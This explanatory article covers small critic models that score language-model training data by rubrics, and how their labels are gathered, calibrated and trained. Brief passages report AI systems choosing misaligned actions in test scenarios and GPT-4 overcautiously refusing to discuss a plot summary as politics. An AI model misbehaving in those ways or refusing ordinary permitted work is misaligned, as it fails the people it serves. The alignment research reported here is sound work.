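# Small critic models that score training data and generate contrastive examples

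## What a data critic is and what its scores are used for

A data critic is a small machine-learning model that rates documents against a rubric, a set of written criteria with score levels. People who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use critics to sort the text those models learn from. A much larger model, the teacher, first rates a sample of documents by the rubric. Developers then train the critic to reproduce the teacher's ratings and use it to rate the remaining documents. Some critics also write a short justification with the score.

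A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, this text comes mostly from the public web, along with books, code and research papers. Each page, file or article counts as one training document. Developers who don't run their own web crawler usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, which would take one person about 4,200 years to read at one minute per page without sleep. A raw crawl is full of menus, boilerplate and gibberish. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that such text can make the trained model worse, but that filtering too hard leaves too little to train on.

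A large model could label every document in a corpus, but this can be expensive. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) set out to cut a web corpus down to what American children learn by fifth grade. It estimated that labelling the whole corpus with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about $46 million, even though the corpus holds less than a tenth of the text in its parent collection. The researchers instead had a large model label a subset and trained two classifiers on the labels. They used a very light classifier for a first pass, then one that needs fifty times as much compute for the roughly 266 million documents that remained.

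Small models use much less compute and can be nearly as accurate as large ones. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a critic with half a billion parameters ran fifty times as fast as its 32-billion-parameter teacher. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues searched for text that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged. On synthetic test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 out of 1 but cost too much to run over the whole corpus, so they scanned it with a far smaller model that scored 0.94.

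### One page, from rubric to score

Penedo and colleagues, at the company Hugging Face, built a dataset called FineWeb-Edu using a procedure that many later projects have copied. An imaginary web page can show how it works. On this page, a tour operator explains how volcanoes erupt, clearly enough for a ten-year-old, with a price list underneath.

The rubric rates how useful a page would be for teaching up to grade-school level by adding points, to a maximum of five. The volcano page earns one point for basic information on an educational topic, which counts even amid advertising. It earns a second for touching on a school subject, and a third for being coherent and introducing key ideas from the curriculum. A fourth point requires something close to a textbook chapter, with substantial content and very little irrelevant material, so the price list disqualifies the page.

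The teacher was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its prompt contained the rubric, the page, and instructions to write a justification of up to 100 words followed by the total score. Penedo and colleagues ran it on 460,000 random pages. Suppose the volcano page was one of them and received a total of 3.

The critic has two parts. An embedding model, which the team took ready-made and left unchanged, turns a document d into a list of numbers e(d). A linear regression turns that list into a score:

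s(d) = w · e(d) + b

Training on 410,000 of the teacher's ratings sets the weights w and the constant b. The formula doesn't include the rubric, so the rubric's wording about textbooks and exercises affects the critic only through those ratings. The critic can also learn tendencies in those ratings that the rubric never mentions. For the volcano page, the critic might return 2.8, which rounds to 3.

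The threshold for keeping a document was also 3, so the page stays. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Scoring all 15 trillion took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, much less than the roughly 80,000 hours used for the project's test models. On 50,000 pages held back from training, the critic's keep-or-drop decisions reached an F1 of 82%, measured against the teacher's ratings, with no human ratings involved.

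### Four uses of a score

The simplest use of a critic's scores is to remove low-scoring documents from the training data. In *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024) dropped about 75% of a web corpus that others had already filtered. Their models then matched one trained on the full corpus while using at most 70% of the computing. Keeping a quarter of the documents worked better than keeping half, but keeping only a fifth began to hurt performance. When a score measures harm, developers remove the high-scoring documents instead. They can also combine several scores. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) keeps a document only if it scores above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies removal to single tokens rather than whole documents.

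A strict threshold often leaves less text than a training run needs, so the model trains on the remaining text several times. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) repeated text this way in the filtering experiments of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, where they held the total number of training tokens fixed. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) examines this trade-off between repetition and diversity for German web text. Three critics score coherence, information value and educational quality, and the strictest subset contains only documents that pass all three thresholds. With such strict filtering, the model might train on the volcano page four times without ever seeing a page that scored 2.

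A developer can also keep all the data and label its quality in the text, so the model can still learn from the bad text but sees it marked as bad. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, according to its score, and after training had the model continue from the "good" marker.

The remaining use is to build contrastive pairs, each made of two comparable texts of which one is better by the rubric. If another page about volcanoes scores 1, the tour operator's page becomes the chosen text and the other page the rejected text, with a margin of 2 points. Preference tuning then trains a model to make chosen texts more likely relative to rejected ones. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) uses a similar method to train a retrieval model for search. A small labeller grades documents for a search query, and those graded 2 or higher serve as positive examples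 against the lower-graded ones. These documents are comparable because they share a query. Pretraining documents come without a query, so whoever builds the pair has to find two similar texts or create the second by rewriting or damaging the first.

### Critics and reward models

A data critic is similar to the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and it usually learns from people's choices between two answers. Its scores are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage in which the chatbot produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model computes r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y, while a critic computes s(d) for a document d by itself. The volcano page, for example, has no prompt, so the critic has to score it from what is on the page.

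A model that scores with a rubric may be a data critic or a reward model. *RubriX* (2026) describes a fast judge that gives a probability to each level of a written rubric, but this judge is closer to a reward model because its input is a conversation, a response and a criterion.

Some models fall between reward functions and data critics. Korbak and colleagues call their scorer a reward function, but they applied it to ordinary training text. For offensive language, they used a 124-million-parameter classifier of toxic comments, which had every feature of a data critic except a rubric. The model in *CriticGen* (2026) instead scores an answer to a question. It also produces a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer, so the original and the rewrite could serve as a contrastive pair.

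Stored conversations are the hardest case because each is both an answer to a prompt and a document to train on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic filtered about 10,000 conversations in which an AI was tempted to misbehave, using a prompted language model to keep those in which the AI resisted. Training on the conversations it kept lowered the rate of misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the company's RLHF preference model, a reward model, did worse. The team thinks this was because the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good conduct looked like in such situations. This seems a good reason not to use a reward model as a critic merely because both return a number.

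### From likeness to Wikipedia to written rubrics

Early quality scores measured how closely a web page resembled reference text such as Wikipedia. *CCNet* (2019) trained language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and scored each page by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), trained a classifier to distinguish raw Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI then sampled mostly high-scoring pages and included some lower-scoring ones.

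Scoring text by its resemblance to approved text also favours the kinds of people who wrote the approved text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that GPT-3's filter favoured writing from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, although its statistical model explained only a small part of the variation in scores. The method is still used, with other reference texts. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tried instructions and question-and-answer material as positive examples, including forum posts joined to their top-voted answers.

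Korbak and colleagues scored text on human preferences about offensive language, private information and code style, rather than on resemblance. Adding quality labels to the training text lowered the average toxicity score of a small model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with a tag that marks harmful passages and a purpose-built safety critic that scores documents from 0 to 5.

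In 2023, the year of Korbak's experiments, a large model was first used as a teacher, rating examples to train a small critic. For *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Microsoft researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for their value to a beginner, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings for a collection of 35 million. In June 2024, Kong and colleagues at Apple and Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face both applied the method to general web text. Apple's team explained that the method uses two models because the labels should come from the most capable model available, but the filter has to run over roughly a hundred billion documents.

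FineWeb-Edu became the usual template, probably in part because Hugging Face released the data, the teacher's ratings and the critic. Its results also helped. A test model's score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on the ARC science questions. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) call the procedure dominant since 2024 but object to giving each document a single score. A carefully reasoned legal analysis can still score low as teaching material. Their own critics annotate 18 properties in 57 languages, so a developer can select text with deep reasoning and little advertising. This extends FineWeb-Edu's method, which also used a teacher and a small model.

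### Why alignment researchers use critics

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, use critics partly to find text that should be left out of a model's training data. After Chen and colleagues filtered out weapons material, a model's accuracy on questions about those weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the drop of 2.9 percentage points removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

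They also want to select or write text that shows the conduct they hope for. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from its training text brought that down to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AIs behave well, about 1% of the total, brought it down to 9%. Those documents covered scenarios like the ones in the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no documents. The experiment gives a reason to want a tool that can recognise good conduct in a text, but it used a blocklist to remove text and did not test whether a critic could be that tool.

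Two other projects do use a critic this way. Maini and colleagues turned documents with harm scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran the same critic over about 500 million documents. They inserted a short first-person reflection expressing the values they wanted into text that scored 3 or higher, and into an equal quantity of harmless text. The resulting models resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than a model trained with the harmful documents filtered out. Both projects used the critic to find text worth answering or rewriting, and *From Data to Device* (2026) does the same with German pages that fall just short of a quality threshold.

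### Three questions for the evidence

FineWeb-Edu's 82% measures the critic's agreement with Llama, so it doesn't show whether the critic follows the rubric correctly. Llama may apply the rubric differently than a teacher or parent would, and the critic may fail to reproduce Llama's scores.

The pairs may not teach what their builders intended. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem with single conversations. Every conversation that passed their filter showed the right behaviour, but the model trained on them still misbehaved in 15% of the tests.

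A document's score can change when somebody edits the text or replaces the critic, but the change may not match human judgement. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia was enough to raise its educational score. If the volcano page went from 3 to 4 that way, somebody would have to read both versions to find out whether it had become a better lesson.

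## Writing the rubric and collecting the labels the critic learns from

FineWeb-Edu's rubric is written as points to add up, but Penedo and colleagues presumably meant each level to replace the one below it. The second point goes to a page that touches on education but "does not align closely with educational standards", so an excellent textbook chapter would miss that point if the rubric were read literally. When Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, looked for examples of every level among roughly 450,000 of Llama's ratings, they found only 11 pages with a 5, the top score. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses the rubric's wording and adds only information about the page's language.

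A true additive scale gives each point for a separate property. The scale in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) gives one point each for educational relevance, coherent structure, simple language and other properties. Two pages that both score 3 may have little in common, because the total doesn't show which points each page earned.

Many newer rubrics therefore score each property separately. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 14 criteria, and Idahl and colleagues scored up to 18 properties. In *Edu-QuRating*, the teacher model judges each dimension independently, since a lively lesson can still be wrong. It treats school level only as a label, because a text for five-year-olds isn't worse than one for fifteen-year-olds. Even a sensible dimension can work badly for some kinds of text. *Edu-QuRating*'s accuracy scores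 for preschool material fell into two clusters, possibly because fairy tales were scored as inaccurate.

Separate scores still have to become one decision, and an average can hide a serious fault. Take an invented rubric for pages that explain science to ten-year-olds:

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The main explanation is wrong | Right in outline, with small errors | Right throughout |
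| Clarity | A ten-year-old would be lost | Clear with an adult's help | Clear without help |
| Completeness | Only names the topic | Describes what happens | Explains why it happens |
| Focus | Mostly advertising | Explanation mixed with other material | Almost nothing but the explanation |

A page passes if its average score is at least 4 and no dimension scores 2 or lower, a condition called the floor rule. The rubric also has a hard check, which is a test with a fixed consequence. If the main explanation contains a false statement, the page can score at most 2 for accuracy.

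The tour operator's volcano page might get 5 for accuracy, 5 for clarity, 4 for completeness and, because of its price list, 3 for focus. A rival page is clear, thorough and free of advertising, but children who read it would learn, wrongly, that lava comes from the Earth's core. It gets 2 for accuracy and 5 for the other three. Both pages average 4.25, but the first passes and the second fails.

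Minder and colleagues used the same average and floor for the first-person reflections they inserted into training documents. They rated each reflection from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, tone and grounding in their constitution, a written list of the values they wanted the model to hold. Hard checks covered faults they could name in advance. A reflection on harmful text that cited no article of the constitution got the lowest grounding score. A reflection with a stock opening, or one that summarized without engaging with the values at stake, could score at most 3 on the affected dimensions.

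### Where the criteria come from

Researchers often begin with their own idea of good text and then adjust the rubric's wording. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) settled on four questions, one each about writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. The teacher favoured literary prose when the style question said "beautiful" and academic prose when it said "polished", so the final version uses both words. Adding "trivia" to the question about facts helped the teacher recognise facts about niche topics and fictional worlds.

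Li and colleagues based their first prompts on the Common Core, a set of American school standards, and used software to refine the wording.

Other teams have the teacher propose the criteria. Peng and colleagues collected the documents that a language model predicted best and worst, and asked GPT-4 what made each one unusual. They condensed the answers into 13 criteria and added an overall score. One of the 13, "sensitivity", came from a refusal. Given a plot summary about a fugitive antiwar radical, GPT-4 replied that it couldn't discuss politics, and the researchers filed this reply under sensitive topics. In *MIRA* (2026), the teacher freely names 15 dimensions for each sample document. The researchers then group similar answers and fix 15 dimensions for each group of sources, so that code and prose don't have to share a rubric. A shared rubric can misrate some documents, as a general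 one with five dimensions in *Introspective X Training* (2026) seems to have done by rating tidy boilerplate code too highly.

Whoever writes the criteria will probably change them after reading some examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people who were grading the output of language models. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. Several added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. The paper calls this criteria drift, which is a good reason to try a rubric on a few dozen texts before paying for thousands of labels.

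### Scoring one text or comparing two

In pointwise rating, the teacher scores each text on its own. In pairwise rating, it picks the better of two. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten texts by writing style and had GPT-3.5 judge them both ways. They measured agreement with their own ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Pairwise choices reached 0.79, while scores out of ten reached 0.61. Ten texts make 45 pairs, so if there were no ties, pairwise rating put about 40 pairs in the right order and pointwise rating about 36. A difference of about four pairs is weak evidence that pairwise rating is better, and the teacher was a model from 2023.

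*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from 350,000 judgements of AI systems' answers. Individual judges favour particular systems, and adding more test questions doesn't cancel this out. On one set of chatbot questions, this bias limited the reliability of a single pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time, to 0.80 out of 1. With pairwise choices among 11 systems, the limit was 0.99. These judges were comparing systems over many answers, though, which is easier than ranking two single documents.

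Pairwise rating also has faults. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Wettig and colleagues guarded against this by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. A forced choice can also produce a winner where there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each gave two sets of answers nearly equal average scores, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, the judges still picked winners, but the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison.

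*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a more worrying finding for anyone building contrastive pairs. Irrelevant features that a judge favored swayed its pairwise choices more than its scores. If such a feature decides which text is chosen, preference tuning will teach the model to produce that feature.

A better pointwise prompt can also narrow the gap. Anand found that a more specific template, a ten-point scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for reliable scores from 18 to 3.

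### How comparisons become scores

Filtering a corpus takes a score for every document, so a developer who collects comparisons has to convert them. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each text i a score s_i. The chance that text i beats text j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

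Equal scores give each text a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Rearranging the formula gives the difference in scores from the results:

s_i − s_j = ln(P/(1 − P))

Suppose the teacher prefers volcano page A to page B in three comparisons out of four, and page B to page C in three out of four. Each result means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so if C's score is 0, B's is 1.10 and A's is 2.20. The model then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If the teacher preferred A to C only 70% of the time, no scores would fit all three results exactly. The standard method then picks the scores that make the results as a whole most probable.

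Adding 5 to every score would change none of these probabilities. A Bradley–Terry score of 3 therefore doesn't mean "good enough" the way FineWeb-Edu's 3 does, and the developer has to find a threshold some other way. The median thresholds in *Edu-QuRating*, for example, let through 16% of the documents. The basic formula also doesn't allow ties, though *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions that do.

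In real data, comparisons rarely link documents in a chain from A to B to C. Wettig and colleagues collected 250,000 pairs for each question from 500,000 documents, so the average document appeared in only one pair. The comparisons alone could not place all the documents on one scale. The critic can do this because it computes s from the text, and what it learns from one pair carries over to similar texts. Once trained, it scores documents one at a time, like a critic trained on pointwise ratings.

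### What the comparisons cost

Peng and colleagues chose pointwise rating for DataMan partly because it is cheaper. Rating N documents takes N ratings, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) comparisons, or almost 1.3 billion for the 35,700 documents they labelled. They also counted 40 predictions per pair for QuRating, which sampled the teacher's answer repeatedly to measure the teacher's confidence. GPT-4's ratings of the 35,700 documents on all 14 criteria and the subject area cost $13,858, or 39 cents per document.

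The calculation overstates the difference, because nobody has to compare every pair. Still, 250,000 pairs with 40 predictions each make 10 million predictions per criterion. *Edu-QuRating* asked its teacher to choose A or B once in each order and used the probability of each answer instead of sampling repeatedly, which took a twentieth of the calls. In a check on 500 samples, these probabilities differed from the repeated-sampling estimates by less than 0.03 on average. Pointwise rating probably still needs fewer calls, since the teacher can read a text once and rate it on every criterion.

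Peng and colleagues also argue that a filter only has to separate acceptable documents from unacceptable ones. They tried DataMan on ten texts ranging from literature to random characters, and found that even people struggled to rank the top three by style. DataMan gave six of the ten an overall score of 4, including the opening of an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel and a review of a sushi restaurant.

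Equal scores for the novel and the review are fine for a filter with a threshold of 4, because it keeps both texts. They are much less useful for contrastive pairs, where the margin would be zero. Pointwise labels seem better for deciding what to keep, and pairwise labels for choosing between two decent texts.

### Criteria from thirty pairs

Comparisons can also help to find the criteria. In *CritiQ*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) started with people's choices and searched for criteria that would reproduce them. Team members marked the better text in each of 25 pairs of Python files, 30 pairs of mathematical texts and 30 pairs of texts that called for logical reasoning.

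The search started from 342 criteria that a language model had extracted from papers about datasets. For each criterion that suited the subject, a 72-billion-parameter model compared the two texts in every pair, with the option to abstain if the criterion didn't apply. GPT-4o then kept the criteria that matched people's choices most often, rewrote those in the middle after reviewing their errors, and replaced the worst. A rewritten criterion was kept only if it was at least as accurate as the old one. After three to five rounds, a majority vote across the final criteria decided which text was better.

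The researchers used this vote to label 25,000 new pairs in each subject, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on those labels using the Bradley–Terry formula. They tested every stage on separate pairs that people had judged. Averaged over the three subjects, the large model without criteria agreed with people 76% of the time. Voting on the criteria raised this to 87%, and the small critic reached 90%. A critic can beat the vote it learned from because training on thousands of labels can average out some of the vote's random mistakes.

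These tests were easier than real use. Guo and colleagues removed the doubtful cases by keeping only the test pairs on which all three annotators agreed, and the annotators were the researchers themselves. The 11-point gain from the criteria is more convincing than the final 90%, because both methods were tested on the same pairs. But with 25 training pairs, a single pair changes a criterion's accuracy by four points or more. Guo and colleagues warn that rewriting the criteria too much overfits them to these few pairs.

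### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can mislead, because two raters who accept most texts will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a teacher model each accept 60 of 100 texts. They both accept 50, both reject 30, and disagree on the other 20, so p_o is 0.80. If they had decided independently, they would both have accepted 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the texts and both rejected 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.28/0.48, or 0.58, which means the raters achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

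Now suppose both accept 90 of the 100 texts and again agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is −0.11. They both accepted 80 texts, but there was no text they both rejected. If the rubric is meant to find bad text, this teacher is useless, even though the agreement rate is still 80%.

For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

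### Fifty revisions of one prompt

Minder and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they brought a model's ratings closer to people's. Their judge, the large open model Kimi K2.5, rated the inserted reflections by the rubric described above. A teacher model that labels documents for a critic needs the same kind of calibration.

The team sampled documents from all six levels of a safety score and had several models write reflections on them. Six reviewers, all co-authors, wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections. Each review contained the four scores, an accept or reject verdict, and notes. Reviewers could comment on one another's reviews, and when the outcome of a discussion differed from a single review, the team followed the discussion. More than half of the reflections must have had only one review, so the data give limited information about how well the reviewers agreed.

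The team then revised the judge's prompt about 50 times with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, which could read the reviews and discussions and propose changes. They compared the judge's reasoning with the reviewers' notes and rejected changes that produced the right score for the wrong reason. Kappa between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers' rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with about 80% agreement on whether to accept. The highest individual measurement was 0.62.

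Running the same prompt again could change kappa by about 0.13. A revision that appeared to add 0.05 might therefore have added nothing, so the team tested one change at a time and didn't pursue small gains. The full rise of 0.18 is only a little larger than the usual variation between runs.

The human reviews also changed, because the team discussed and added to them while it was still rewriting the guidelines and the prompt. It calculated some of the kappas only after the last reviews were in. Minder and colleagues therefore call the numbers illustrative. Criteria drift makes such changes hard to avoid. A team that needs a firm figure can finish the guidelines first, then have people rate new texts and measure the judge on those.

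### Separate labels for tuning and testing

Fresh texts are also necessary because the best score found during tuning is partly luck. If 50 prompts would each agree with people on 75% of texts in the long run, their scores on a sample of 80 texts will typically be off by about five percentage points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score around 86%, which is 11 points above its long-run agreement. Successive revisions of one prompt make similar mistakes, so tuning usually inflates the score by less than this.

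Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, measured how well a tuned judge prompt works on new texts. They rated generated texts for faithfulness to a set of facts, used 540 of them to tune a prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and held out another 108. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.56 on the tuning texts but only 0.35 on the held-out texts. Kimi K3, with the same prompt, scored 0.71 on both. Another judge's kappa rose by 0.05, which gives some idea of how much results on 108 texts can vary by chance. DeepSeek's fall was about four times as large.

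The choice of judge affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. On the five-point scale, DeepSeek rated the models 0.18 points lower on false facts, while Kimi rated them only 0.05 points lower.

The split has to be by document, because otherwise two reviews of one text could end up on opposite sides. Minder and colleagues split theirs this way and kept a quarter of the documents out of the calibration. Texts used as examples in the prompt also belong with the tuning labels, and the balance of accepted and rejected examples matters. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose examples were mostly accepted answers became so lenient that measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 percentage points. Mostly rejected examples had no matching effect. Balancing the examples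 removed the leniency, but the judge's individual verdicts remained unreliable. Peng and colleagues left examples out of DataMan's prompt because they feared this kind of bias.

### Choosing a teacher for 35 languages

Human labels can also be used to choose the teacher model. Ali and colleagues needed a teacher for JQL, their project to filter data in 35 European languages. They took 100 pages from each of FineWeb-Edu's score levels from 0 to 4, plus the 11 pages that scored 5, and recruited 15 people to rate them by the FineWeb-Edu rubric. In a pilot, some raters misunderstood the task despite written instructions, so the team held a training session before the main rating. Three people then rated each page, and at least two of them gave the same score on 78.5% of the pages. On a few pages, the scores were more than three points apart. The team reread those pages and concluded that their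 educational value was a matter of opinion.

The researchers machine-translated the 511 pages into all 35 languages and compared 12 open models on them. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings match, with 1 meaning identical order. Gemma-3-27B came first with an average of 0.70. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-3.1-24B both reached 0.68, and the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.46. Above that size, larger models did not reliably score higher. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.68, while a Qwen model eight times its size scored 0.63. The researchers chose the best model from each of the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and had all three rate up to 500,000 web pages in each language.

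Translation let the team test every language on the same pages with one set of human ratings. It can't show how well the teachers handle pages originally written in Maltese or Basque, or whether an English-language idea of grade-school material suits those pages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) chose its teacher and prompt using 50 pages originally written in Romanian, which the researchers rated themselves, and 50 translated pages from FineWeb-Edu. The translated pages kept the scores from FineWeb-Edu's own critic, so half of the sample tested how well candidates agreed with another model. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* compared three candidates and chose Llama-3.3-70B over Gemma-3-27B. Llama also scored higher than Gemma on JQL's German pages, 0.69 to 0.68.

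Ali and colleagues preferred a ranking measure because they cared more about finding the best pages than about the exact scores. Gemma ranked pages best, but its exact scores matched people's relatively poorly. A teacher that scored every page one point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. Llama's ratings averaged 0.77 points above people's on the 100 texts that people rated for *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. A uniform one-point offset does no harm if the developer keeps the top tenth of the pages, but with a fixed threshold of 3 it lets in pages that people would have scored a 2.

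## Training a small model to reproduce the scores

A random sample of web pages contains very few excellent ones, so a critic trained on it has few examples of top scores to learn from. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* compares the critic with its teacher on 46,867 pages left out of training. The teacher gave 57% of these pages a 1 and only 125 of them a 5. The critic gave a 5 to one of those 125 pages and a 3 to most of the others.

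This did little harm in FineWeb-Edu, which kept every page scoring 3 or higher. But the critic would be useless for picking out the best pages, and sampling more pages at random is an inefficient fix, because the teacher would have to rate nearly 190,000 of them to find 500 that deserve a 5.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), researchers at the company Reflection describe using an older, weaker classifier to find better candidates for labelling. They chose several hundred thousand documents from 522 million that had rough quality scores. The best selection method kept a base of ordinary documents and added extra ones in rare formats or with middling to high rough scores.

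*CriticGen* used GPT-5 to write an answer whenever a question had none at some score level. A critic trained on these answers may learn to recognise GPT-5's imitations of poor answers, which may not closely resemble real ones.

Labelling can also be split between two teachers. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a project on medical web text, used a model with 30 billion parameters to rate a million documents and one with 235 billion to rate 100,000. It used 90,000 of the second set for training and 10,000 for testing. Idahl and colleagues had to label a small number of documents by hand because the content filters on commercial models blocked them. This problem is likely to affect anyone training a critic to find harmful text, since the blocked documents are the ones most needed for training.

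The test documents should resemble the corpus even if the training documents don't. Reflection tested its critic on a natural sample of web pages. For another classifier, which detects faulty transcriptions of scanned pages, it oversampled likely faults in the test set too. It then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a page with ten times the usual chance counted a tenth as much.

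### fastText: averaging the words

The cheapest critics use fastText, a classifier that Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, designed to run on ordinary processors. It computes the probability of each label from the words in the document:

p = softmax(BAx)

Here x lists each word's share of the words in the document. The matrix A holds a short list of numbers for each word, so Ax is the average of those lists over the document. B turns this average into one number per label, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the labels are "keep" and "drop", the probability of "keep" can serve as the score.

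Training adjusts A and B to minimise this loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log pₙ(yₙ)

The term pₙ(yₙ) is the probability the classifier gives the teacher's label for document n. A document adds 0.11 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Joulin and colleagues could train on more than a billion words in less than ten minutes.

Averaging the word vectors discards word order, so "lava comes from the mantle, not the core" and "lava comes from the core, not the mantle" get the same score. fastText can also count pairs of neighbouring words, which raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in tests on reviews and other short texts. That would hardly help here, because the two sentences differ in only one pair, "mantle not" against "core not", and the classifier would have to learn from other documents that the first is a good sign. fastText can detect the vocabulary of advertising or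 gambling, but it's a poor choice for a rubric about accuracy or reasoning.

### Encoders with a scoring head

FineWeb-Edu's critic uses an encoder, a kind of embedding model that, unlike fastText, takes the order and context of words into account. Developers add a small final layer, called a head, to produce the score. Hugging Face trained only the head, while others train the encoder too.

A regression head produces one number, and the usual loss is the average squared difference from the teacher's score:

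L = (1/N) Σ (s(dₙ) − yₙ)²

A classification head instead gives each score level a probability and uses the same kind of loss as fastText. Suppose ten pages look alike to the encoder, and the teacher gave nine of them a 3 and one a 5. A regression head minimizes its loss by giving all ten a 3.2, while a classification head does so by giving level 3 a probability of 90% and level 5 a probability of 10%. Either way, all ten pages end up with a 3, which is probably one reason why FineWeb-Edu's critic almost never gives a 5.

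The regression loss treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though the rubric's levels may not be evenly spaced. The classification loss ignores the order of the levels, so it penalizes confusing a 5 with a 1 no more than confusing it with a 4. With regression, the developer also has to choose a rounding rule, and *Where Does the Signal Live?* compares three. For example, the volcano page's score of 2.8 passes a threshold of 3 if scores round to the nearest whole number but fails if they round down.

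*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) used a classification head for French and English web text. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 250,000 documents in each language as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness together. The researchers stored Llama's probability for each label so that they could redraw the boundaries between levels later. They first trained the encoder to predict the subject area as well, but this made its quality labels worse, so they dropped it.

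The finished critic reached an F1 of 75% against Llama's labels. It gave the same label as Llama on 81% of 10,000 test documents and confused low with high on only 109. It was least reliable on documents that Llama labeled low, rating 37% of them medium or high.

### Text beyond the window

Many encoders accept only 512 tokens, roughly 400 words of English, and Godey and colleagues cut every document to that length. If the tour operator's price list starts after that point on the volcano page, it can't lower the page's score. A page that opens with a long menu or a cookie notice may score too low, because less of its main text fits within the limit.

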